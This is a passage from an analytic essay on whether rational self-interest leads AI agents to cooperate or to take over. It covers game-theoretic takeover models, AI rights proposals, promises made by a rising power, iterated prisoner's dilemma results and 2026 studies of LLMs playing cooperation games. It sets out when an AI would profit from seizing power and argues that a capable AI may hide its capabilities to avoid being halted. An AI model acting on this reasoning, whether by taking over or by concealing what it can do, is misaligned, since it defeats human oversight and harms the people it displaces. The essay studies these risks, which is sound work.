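With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the loss incurred in taking over. The AI will take over unless *C* is more than 48.75 steps of reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per step, that threshold falls to 3.74. With γ at 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the AI wouldn't take over even if *C* were zero.

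Saklakov concludes that the short-sighted AI is the safe one, while Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted could backfire by turning them into plunderers. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how humans affect the AI. Thompson assumes that humans produce the AI's future income, so a patient AI looks after them. If humans instead contribute nothing to the AI's reward and might shut it down at any moment, as Saklakov assumes, a patient AI gets rid of the danger. A patient agent cares about its future, so how it treats others depends on how they affect that future.

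Saklakov's result also depends on the assumptions that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns just as much afterwards. In the first example, if losing human help halved the AI's reward, taking over would be worth only 49.5, even at no cost, and cooperating would be better. The same would be true if the takeover had only an even chance of success and failure meant being shut down.

The threat of shutdown in this model is the same however well the AI behaves, so it isn't a punishment. If humans never shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 and taking over at most 99. Raising *p* strengthens the AI's reason to attack without giving it any reason to behave. Fear of punishment can therefore make agents follow norms only if agents who follow them are safe.

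Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over and both sides know it, humans will try to shut it down before it can, and no stable peace is possible.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that existing law creates this conflict. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's can expect this, so threatening it with further penalties won't deter it. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

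Giving AIs a right not to be deleted, the obvious remedy, would not reliably prevent conflict. Humans would lose something by respecting this right and gain nothing in return, so an AI would doubt that they would keep respecting it. The right also fails for many payoffs. Suppose a side that attacks while the other does not gets 3,999. If humans stop deleting AIs but still make them work for human ends, they must leave an AI with at least the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans then get no more than 2,999, so they would rather ignore the AI and get 3,000, and an AI that humans ignore does best by attacking them.

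Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than it could have got by attacking, and an attack would end the deals.

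The proposal leaves out the possibility that agents may value later gains less, on the grounds that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is true only of very patient agents. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 1 per cent less than the one before it, an endless series adds up to 3/(1 − 0.99), which is 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount factor γ has to be above 0.9994 per deal. That could hold, because AIs might make a huge number of deals in a year, but the proposal depends on it.

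Even if the deals are worth enough, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since an agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help with this too, by showing each side that the other expects peace. They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. In one randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but both peoples need peace for many reasons besides share prices, and neither can do without human beings, as an AI might.

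Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which have something to lose in a war. In their example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and the humans could keep the peace only by settling for less than 2 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before peace stopped being worthwhile for it. They may be right, but the terms of peace can become very bad for the weaker side long before that.

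### Promises from a rising power

An agent that is growing stronger also has trouble making promises that others can rely on. Suppose humans can still halt an AI's development. If they do, each side gets 50 this year and 50 next year. If they don't, next year's total will rise to 300, but the AI will be too strong to halt. The AI promises the humans 60 of the 300, which would leave both sides better off than halting. By next year, however, the humans will have lost the power that gave the AI a reason to make the promise. They will be able to secure only 10, so the AI will gain by giving them 10 instead of 60. The humans foresee this and halt the AI now. As a result, they get 10 less and the AI gets 190 less than if both sides could have relied on the promise.

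Mohseni (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Scholars of war use the same reasoning to explain why a declining power may attack a rising one. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible examples.

Even if the AI is sincere when it makes the promise, it has to show that it will still want to keep its word when it no longer needs to. An AI may be better able to show this than a rising state because, as Bostrom suggests, it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others inspect the change. But Mohseni warns that any such commitment would have to bind an agent that may one day outwit whoever enforces it. Humans should therefore insist on the commitment while they can still halt the AI.

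That requires knowing how capable the AI is. If humans will halt any AI that looks highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to appear weaker than it is. This is true even of an AI that means well, if it values continuing its work. So humans can't infer from the concealment that the AI is hostile, and tests may fail to show how capable it is when humans most need to know.

Salib and Goldstein are only partly right that contract rights largely avoid these problems because trade creates wealth for both sides. In the example, the humans still halt the AI even though output trebles, because the stronger party doesn't have to share the larger total.

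### When peace leaves the weaker side worse off

Bargaining may not leave both sides better off than they would have been on their own, even if nobody fights. It guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what that party would get without a deal. Mohseni points out that an AI can push the humans' disagreement point below what they had before the AI existed. It could do this without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy. The humans might then accept a deal that is better than no deal but still leaves them poorer than if the AI had never been built. Gauthier's proviso forbids this, but nothing in Mohseni's model enforces it.

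Mohseni asks how much leverage humans need over an AI that doesn't care about them. Let *d* be the share of its output that the AI would lose without their help, and *k* the share they could destroy if the talks failed. Let *h* be the share of all resources that would make humans as well off as they were before AI. The AI will agree to leave them that much only if

*h* < *d* + *k*

Suppose humans need 20 per cent of the output. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, they may be able to get a good enough deal. If robots reduce that loss to 10 per cent, humans can't, unless they can also destroy more than 10 per cent of what the AI produces. The AI's productivity isn't part of the condition, but it matters indirectly, because the same damage is a smaller share of a larger output.

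Enough leverage makes it possible for people to get a good deal from an AI but doesn't guarantee one. If the AI is a much better bargainer, it will pay people only enough to keep them working. It will also pay very little for anything that several groups can supply, because they will undercut each other. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, would bargain from a strong position, and they might not share the proceeds with everyone else.

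Biology and history offer examples of a weaker partner disappearing once the stronger one no longer needs it. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and help supply the cells with energy. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do one of their essential jobs. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as ever, and presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

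Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AIs will come to need humans less and that humans will be able to do them proportionately less damage. AIs could remain dependent on humans if people keep finding new kinds of work that AIs can't do. Mohseni also accepts that an AI with modest wants might get everything it needs without taking anything from humans. Humans would then be no worse off, although the AI would no longer gain anything from them.

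Without enforcement, laws like those Salib and Goldstein propose could protect humans only while the AI gains more from obeying them than from breaking them. Mohseni replies that if another AI enforces them, we need to know why it would take the humans' side.

### What a decisive strategic advantage changes

For an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, *c* in the Bit Universe is close to zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such an agent to take whatever action brings it the most resources from the region where humans live. If filling the region with robotic laboratories brought far more than trade, it would build them, even if nobody could live there afterwards.

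The advantage means that nobody can stop the agent, but it doesn't make everybody useless to it. Thompson's monopolist has such an advantage and still keeps people alive, because it wants what they produce. So for an agent that has no concern for others, the models suggest four broad possibilities:

| | The agent needs what others produce | The agent doesn't need what others produce |
|---|---|---|
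| **Others can do it serious harm** | It trades with them | It leaves them alone |
| **Others can't do it serious harm** | It taxes or enslaves them | It takes whatever it can use |

An agent has reason to follow anything like ordinary moral rules only in the top row. Waser and Hall's strongest examples belong in the top left, where people have nearly always been in their dealings with society as a whole. The paperclip machine and the pi machine may be there too, as long as they are about equally strong. If the pi machine learned to turn iron into processors by itself, it would still leave a well-defended neighbour alone, but it would no longer have a reason to trade.

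An agent can also misjudge its own strength. A machine that has never fought a war can't be sure it would win one, and if losing would mean never achieving its goal, even a small chance of defeat could outweigh a modest gain. This is a good reason for caution, much like the one Hobbes gave would-be rebels, but it weakens as the machine learns more, so by itself it won't keep a very capable agent peaceful.

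### How firm is convergence?

All of these models assume an agent that wants more resources or wants to keep running. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked in 2024 what we could predict about an agent whose desires were chosen at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Gallow found that instrumental convergence produces biases but no guarantees. Such an agent is somewhat more likely than not to preserve its desires and to prefer options that leave it with more choices later. But Gallow found no bias towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that the agent will choose what keeps it alive.

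A simple example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose one road leads to a choice between two outcomes, and another leads to a choice among three different ones. If agents rank the five outcomes at random, about three in five will take the second road because their favourite lies down it, and the rest will take the first. If the second road led to 98 of 100 outcomes, nearly every agent would take it.

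This fits Tarsney's finding about agents close to absolute power. Tarsney also thinks results like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's can give only limited support to a general claim about power, because they depend on detailed assumptions about the agent's situation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, assume separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow.

Desires chosen at random have no bias towards survival because they are as likely to favour a world without the agent as a world with it. The pi machine's goal does require survival, since calculating takes time and needs a working machine. Clark points out that an agent with such a goal loses by definition if someone switches it off too early. Its interest in survival comes from its particular goal, not from a tendency shared by all possible goals. People will probably build most AIs for tasks that take time, so many real AIs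 may have this interest.

Weaker convergence is reassuring for anyone worried about AI, but it also weakens the argument for a universal ethics, because Waser and Hall rely on convergence too. Other agents can influence the pi machine only because it wants things they can offer or threaten to take away. Suppose a different machine wants only to calculate one more digit of pi and then switch itself off. It has no reason to conquer anyone, but it also has no use for a good reputation, and once it has its digit, it will not care if somebody destroys it. So if it borrowed a processor for the calculation, it would have no reason to return it.

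If rational agents are merely biased towards convergent instrumental goals, that is a bigger problem for the universalist than for those who warn about AI. A warning can be justified even if only some powerful agents will want to seize resources, but a universal morality has to give every agent a reason to follow it. Tarsney's result further weakens the universalist's case, because convergence is strongest for the agents that have the least to lose by breaking their agreements.

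## Whether rational agents would settle on the same rules

Suppose the pi machine and the paperclip machine are about equally strong, each has goods the other needs, and neither expects this to change. An argument for morality from self-interest has its best chance under these conditions. But even if both machines have reason to follow some rules, this doesn't settle which rules those are, or whether another pair of machines, just as rational, would follow the same ones.

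### Trading every night

When the machines traded only once, each did best by leaving its container empty. If they trade every night, each can respond to what the other did on earlier nights. The simplest threat, which game theorists call the grim strategy, is to fill the container every night until the neighbour leaves one empty, and then never fill it again.

Whether the threat works depends on δ, the weight a machine gives to a payoff on the next night compared with the same payoff tonight. δ may be less than 1 because the machine is impatient or because the trade might end at any time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out in his comments to Flood and Dresher that these are equivalent. He also noted that two players who both follow the grim strategy are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

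With the earlier payoffs, a machine that keeps trading gets 3 every night, for a total value of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If it cheats, it gets 5 tonight and 1 every night afterwards:

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14, but at 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. If one theft brought in 20 instead of 5, the weight would have to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89, for honesty to be worth as much as cheating. A machine might therefore be honest about small things and steal a large one, much like Hume's knave.

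The threat also fails if the machines know which night will be the last. On that night there is no future cooperation to protect, so both will cheat. With the last night settled, both will also cheat on the night before, and so on back to the start. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium for any known number of rounds. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves, which may be why Flood and Dresher's players often cooperated, but a machine could do it easily. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether to play another.

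So patience makes honesty possible but doesn't ensure it. If both machines expect empty containers every night, neither gains by filling its own.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The grim strategy never cooperates again once an opponent has defected. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first tournament attracted 14 entries (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 strategies and hid the length of the games from the players, and Tit for Tat won again.

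Axelrod put this success down to five qualities. Tit for Tat is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is simple. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the other player has. As Waser and Hall would have hoped, it won because it and its opponents both scored well, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

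Later work suggests that Tit for Tat's victory depended heavily on which strategies it faced. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31 per cent. Borufsen's entry is a more elaborate version of Tit for Tat that checks every 25 turns whether its opponent seems random or hostile. Players cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, partly because many entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a tournament of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players. Borufsen's entry came sixteenth, the best result of any original entry.

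Mistakes are also a problem for Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, several of the original entries outscore Tit for Tat.

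Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran more than 45,000 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, and found none that did well everywhere. They keep Axelrod's advice to reciprocate and, if mistakes are rare, his advice not to defect first. But they also recommend being clever, being a little envious, and cooperating about as often as the other players do. Any agent could follow that last rule, but it would make the agent fairly honest in one population and fairly dishonest in another.

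### Extortion between equals

In 2012 it turned out that a player can do much worse things than cheat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix how the two players' gains compare, whatever the other player does. One of their examples needs to remember only the previous round. It cooperates with a probability of 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extortioner did and 7/26 if only the victim did, and it never cooperates after both have defected. In the long run, if *x* is the extortioner's average payoff and *y* is the victim's, then

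*x* − 1 = 3(*y* − 1)

The extortioner's gain above 1, the payoff each would get if both always defected, is three times the victim's. The victim does best by cooperating every time, which gives the extortioner about 3.73 and the victim 1.91. If the victim always defects instead, both get 1.

Both players have the same moves and payoffs, so the extortioner only needs to stick to its strategy while the other player adapts. A victim who understands this can refuse to cooperate in the hope that the extortioner will relent, but Press and Dyson point out that this is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what the victim does. People do seem to give in. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment in which human subjects played against computer programs. They cooperated with the extortionate program as much as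 with a generous one, and increasingly so as the game went on. Half of the extortionate players scored higher than they would have through mutual cooperation.

However, extortion does badly when it spreads. When two such extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other. Both can succeed only if neither gains anything, so each gets 1. Extortioners that recognised each other could avoid this, but according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), any such advantage would probably be short-lived because their opponents would evolve to counteract it. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies. Generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in all but very small populations. A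 generous player accepts mutual cooperation and punishes defection only mildly, so it loses more than its opponent if cooperation breaks down.

This is some of the best evidence that self-interest favours decency, but it depends on extortioners having to deal with one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) agrees that extortion can't be the outcome of evolution in a population, and finds that it can help cooperation get started. But it adds that extortion may allow a host species to enslave the organisms that live inside it. Hosts play against these organisms and not against other hosts, so they never face each other's extortion. The same could be true wherever one kind of agent deals only with another kind.

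### The folk theorem

The machines could trade fairly, cheat every night or live with extortion, and the folk theorem of game theory shows that many other arrangements are possible. Under this theorem, agents can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could hold it to, provided they are patient enough, expect to go on meeting and can see what the others do. In the nightly trade this minimum is 1, because a machine can always get at least that much by leaving its own container empty.

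Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, calls the idea of the proof "absurdly simple". The agents settle on an arrangement, and if one departs from it, the others hold that agent to its minimum payoff from then on. For example, diamond traders in Antwerp pass stones to each other without contracts, and anyone suspected of cheating is shut out of the market for good. Among people who live together, the punishments are usually much milder, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away.

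The theorem also works for unfair arrangements. Suppose the custom is that the paperclip machine fills its container every night and the pi machine fills its own every other night, and that if either breaks the custom, they never trade again. Under this custom, the pi machine averages 4 and the paperclip machine 1.5. At a δ of 0.9, on a night when only the paperclip machine has to fill its container, filling it is worth about 14.2 to that machine and refusing is worth 10. On a night when both have to, filling it is worth about 15.8 and refusing 14. So the paperclip machine does best by filling its container every time, even though it is as strong and as clever as the pi machine.

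Some stable arrangements are bad for everybody. For example, ten machines might follow a custom that each must destroy one of its processors every day. If a machine refuses, the others stop trading with it and with anyone who breaks the boycott. All ten would be better off without the custom, but as long as trade is worth more than a processor a day, no machine can gain by breaking it alone.

*Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* objects that the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability when there are several players. An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by deviating while the others comply, not that agents would ever reach it or return to it after a disturbance. The custom in the valley might well collapse if three machines stopped on the same day. This is a good reason not to expect every possible arrangement to occur in practice, but it counts equally against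 fair arrangements among many players, which depend on the same kind of threat.

The folk theorem supports part of the universalist's case by showing that selfish agents can cooperate without a government or any concern for each other. But it also means that self-interest gives the paperclip machine a reason to follow the local custom, whether that is paying tribute or trading equally. Groups with these different customs would accept different demands without either having reasoned badly, which is what Harman's relativism requires.

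A universalist could instead defend only one rule for all patient agents, which is to follow the existing arrangement as long as doing so is better for them than being punished. But most people would hesitate to call this morality, since it requires the machines in the valley to keep destroying their processors.

### Ways of choosing one arrangement

Rational agents can find it hard even to avoid arrangements that are bad for everyone. Binmore shows why with a game called the stag hunt. Adam and Eve get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 2 each if both give up. If only one gives up, that one gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both do best by hunting together, and neither gains by giving up if the other hunts. But suppose they are used to giving up, and Adam promises to hunt. If Eve believes him, she will hunt too, which gets him 4 instead of 0 if he keeps his promise and 3 instead of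 2 if he breaks it. He would make the promise either way, so Eve can't tell from it whether he will hunt.

Agents without a history of distrust might do better. But even if they agree to waste nothing, they can still choose among many arrangements, as Binmore points out. The tribute custom is one of them, because the paperclip machine can't get more than 1.5 on average unless the pi machine gets less than 4.

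An appeal to symmetry rules out the tribute. If the machines are alike in strength, needs and skill, nothing about them explains why the pi machine should get more, so an equal trade at 3 each seems the only reasonable choice. This argument works well for two agents in exactly the same position, but real agents seldom are, and then they need a theory of what counts as equal treatment.

Theories of bargaining try to supply one, but they disagree. Suppose the machines share a plant that runs for ten hours a day. Every hour is worth 1 to the pi machine. The paperclip machine gets 2.5 from an hour, but it can use only four hours before it runs out of wire. Without a deal, both get nothing. There are at least three candidates for a fair division:

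| Rule | Hours for the pi machine | Hours for the paperclip machine | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 5 | 5 (one of them wasted) | 5 and 10 |
| Nash's solution | 6 | 4 | 6 and 10 |
| Gauthier's relative concession | 7.14 | 2.86 | 7.14 and 7.14 |

Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, which is 60 here. Each machine claims 10, and under Gauthier's rule both give up the same share of their claims. Neither rule depends on the scales the machines use, and both treat the parties symmetrically. The pi machine will prefer Gauthier's rule, and the paperclip machine will prefer Nash's. Each can defend its preference with plausible principles, and it's hard to see what mistake either would be making.

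Agents can also settle on whatever solution stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who have to name the same share of a cake without talking will probably both say half. But what stands out depends on what the agents notice and what they have done before. Five hours each is obvious to anyone counting hours, even though it wastes an hour. Agents who had never thought of dividing time might find something else obvious.

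Evolution might select a rule where reason can't. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game in which two agents each demand a share of a cake, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If everyone demands half, nobody can gain by demanding more or less. But a population can also settle into a state in which half the agents demand two-thirds and the other half demand one-third. Those who demand two-thirds succeed in half of their meetings, and those who demand one-third succeed in all of them, so both average a third of the cake. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only with those who demand one-third, and averages a quarter. However, if more than a third of a newcomer's meetings are with others who demand half, it does better than the rest, and equal sharing can take over. So evolution often favours equal shares, but how often depends on where the population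 starts and who meets whom.

Binmore thinks that human fairness evolved to solve this problem. Vampire bats starve if they fail to feed for several nights, and they share blood with unrelated roostmates that have helped them in the past. Our ancestors, he argues, insured each other against hunger in a similar way and had to settle on one of many stable ways of sharing. He thinks all human fairness norms have the same deep structure, which is close to Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. As evidence, he cites the hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, which shared food, especially meat, very equally in places as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari.

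If Binmore is right, humans have a shared sense of fairness that is more than local custom. But he doesn't think reason required it. He says that if our ancestors had come to share in some other way, those norms would seem just as solid to us. He also suspects that there are no universal principles to be found behind the societies that came after farming. On this account, an agent with a different history would have no reason to share our sense of fairness.

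### Programs that read each other's code

All of this assumes that the agents will meet again. Binmore thinks rational players cannot cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and he sees no puzzle in this because the game's conditions rule cooperation out. Some computer scientists have instead changed what the players know about each other.

Suppose each machine sends a program to make the trade, and each program can read the other's source code before it decides. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither side could gain by sending a different one. A simple program that achieves cooperation compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both machines send this program, both get 3. If one machine sends anything else, the other's program defects, and the machine that switched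 gets at most 1.

However, the match must be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to a program would end the cooperation, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. The program could instead run the other's code to predict what it will do, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

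Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a way round this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "Both FairBots cooperate". If this were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove that this implication holds, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both FairBots cooperate.

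FairBot can cooperate with programs written in other languages, and no program can cheat it if the mathematics it relies on is sound. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could gain by cheating them. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but cheats programs that cooperate unconditionally, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

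PrudentBot defects against agents that cooperate unconditionally. One defense of this uses the example of a common cold. By staying mild, the virus in effect cooperates with you, but you have no obligation to go to the office and help it spread. That is reasonable for a virus, but PrudentBot would also defect against a stranger who cooperated out of trust.

The programs don't solve the problem of choosing among arrangements either, because there are folk theorems for program equilibrium too. The pi machine could send a program that fills its container half the time and accepts only partners that always fill theirs. A paperclip machine that knew this would do best to agree, and the expected payoffs would again be 4 and 1.5. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in games with more than one cooperative outcome, programs like theirs leave the players with a bargaining problem. They also show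 that no program does best against every opponent, since another program can always punish it for some arbitrary feature of its code.

This method requires agents to be fully transparent, while Gauthier needed them to be only translucent. Each side must be certain that the code it reads is the code that will run, and must be able to reason about that code, which could take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single round. Humans have no source code to share. A powerful agent might be able to read everyone else's code while hiding its own, and would then not need to offer good terms.

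### Expecting others to choose alike

The other route to cooperation without repetition relies on similarity between the players. Anatol Rapoport, who later entered Tit for Tat in Axelrod's tournament, argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. So they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they should cooperate because both do better that way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

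The usual objection is that my choice doesn't cause yours, so defection still dominates. Defenders of superrationality reply that if you are my exact copy, I can't hold your choice fixed while I vary my own.

The dispute is between causal decision theory, on which agents should consider only what their acts would bring about, and evidential decision theory, on which they should also consider what their acts are evidence for. If the pi machine assigns probability *s* to its neighbour making the same choice, then on the evidential view cooperating is worth 3*s* and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*). Cooperating is better when *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. On the causal view, defecting is better even if *s* is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed supporters.

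The evidential argument is persuasive for exact copies, but these are rare. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two AI systems built on language models would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions to be exact copies. For partial similarity, they propose a kind of equilibrium in which an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that others will, with some probability, make the same change. At a probability of 0 this is the ordinary equilibrium of game theory, and at 1 it is the case of exact copies. The agents must also know how similar they are. Shared rationality isn't enough for the argument to work, because two excellent planners can disagree about which theory of choice is right, and an agent that reasons causally will defect even against an exact copy of itself.

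Superrationality also works best when the agents face the same choice. If the pi machine could dismantle its neighbour without a fight, and the neighbour could do nothing comparable, they would face different choices. The pi machine could be sure that they reason alike and still expect to lose nothing by attacking.

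## How language models behave in games of cooperation

The pi machine and the paperclip machine are hypothetical, so nobody can observe how they would treat each other. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments were real, but each followed a rule that somebody had written for that one game. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out its own move. Language models are the first non-human reasoners that researchers can put through thousands of such games while varying the model, its instructions or its memory. Waser and Hall expected more intelligent agents to see more clearly that cooperation serves their goals, and five studies from 2026 offer a rough test of this.

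### Meeting once

Tewolde and colleagues gave six models four dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the public goods game, a player can give up 1 point so that all three players, including the contributor, gain half a point each. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2, so each wants to name a number slightly lower than the other's.

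Every model except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, defected almost every time. A version of Gemini 3 Flash that had to answer without written reasoning also defected, so long deliberation wasn't the cause. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, though perhaps not mainly out of kindness. In some cases it identified one move as better but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

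Game theory recommends this behavior to agents with that goal in the prisoner's dilemma, so the models seem able to identify what a selfish player should do.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models, each playing a single prisoner's dilemma, how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. If the score is the chance that both players will make the same choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 75 per cent, so these models switched at roughly the right point. In their written reasoning, the models appealed to their own payoffs and, as the score rose, to superrationality, but they hardly ever mentioned the good of both players.

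The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, because it treated the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. All nine models had the same rules and information, so this is some evidence that capable reasoners can disagree about which theory of choice to follow.

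Cooperation based on similarity would also be easy to exploit, because similarity is easy to fake. When Kundu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, the models still cooperated if the score was high. The models overestimated how alike they were, too. When the score reflected how often two models gave the same answers to a very hard exam, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they averaged 1.62. This kind of cooperation also doesn't help agents that are plainly different, as the two machines are from each other.

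### Giving selfish players a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the games in ways that can make cooperation benefit the players. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players change partners but can see what each new partner did before. Under mediation, players can let a mediator move for them, and everyone knows its plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. Under a contract, which applies only if everyone signs it, players who make certain moves have to pay the others. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

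The table shows average payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps of selection in which more successful models became more common.

| Change to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' and their partners' records | 23 | not tested |
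| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The models still had instructions to maximise their own points, and when they cooperated they mostly justified it by their own payoff or by what would be stable. Their cooperation therefore came from self-interest, as Waser and Hall wanted. Selection favoured cooperation wherever cheats did worse, but elsewhere it made outcomes worse.

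Contracts probably worked best because they leave agents the least to work out. Once everyone has signed a good contract, each agent does better by cooperating than by not cooperating, whatever the others do. But this assumes that someone will collect the payments, the job Hobbes gave to the government. Repeating the game is a better test of whether agents can cooperate without a government, and the result is encouraging. The models achieved more than half of the possible gain at first, and nearly all of it after selection.

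Reputation did worst, which is a problem for Waser's argument because it relies on communities refusing to help people who behave badly. The models punished partners who had just defected, but they didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation if players know enough about each other's past, but giving the models more of this information made them cooperate less.

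Language models sometimes failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to gain by cheating. GPT-5.2, for example, regularly did not choose the stag in the stag hunt.

### Playing without a stated goal

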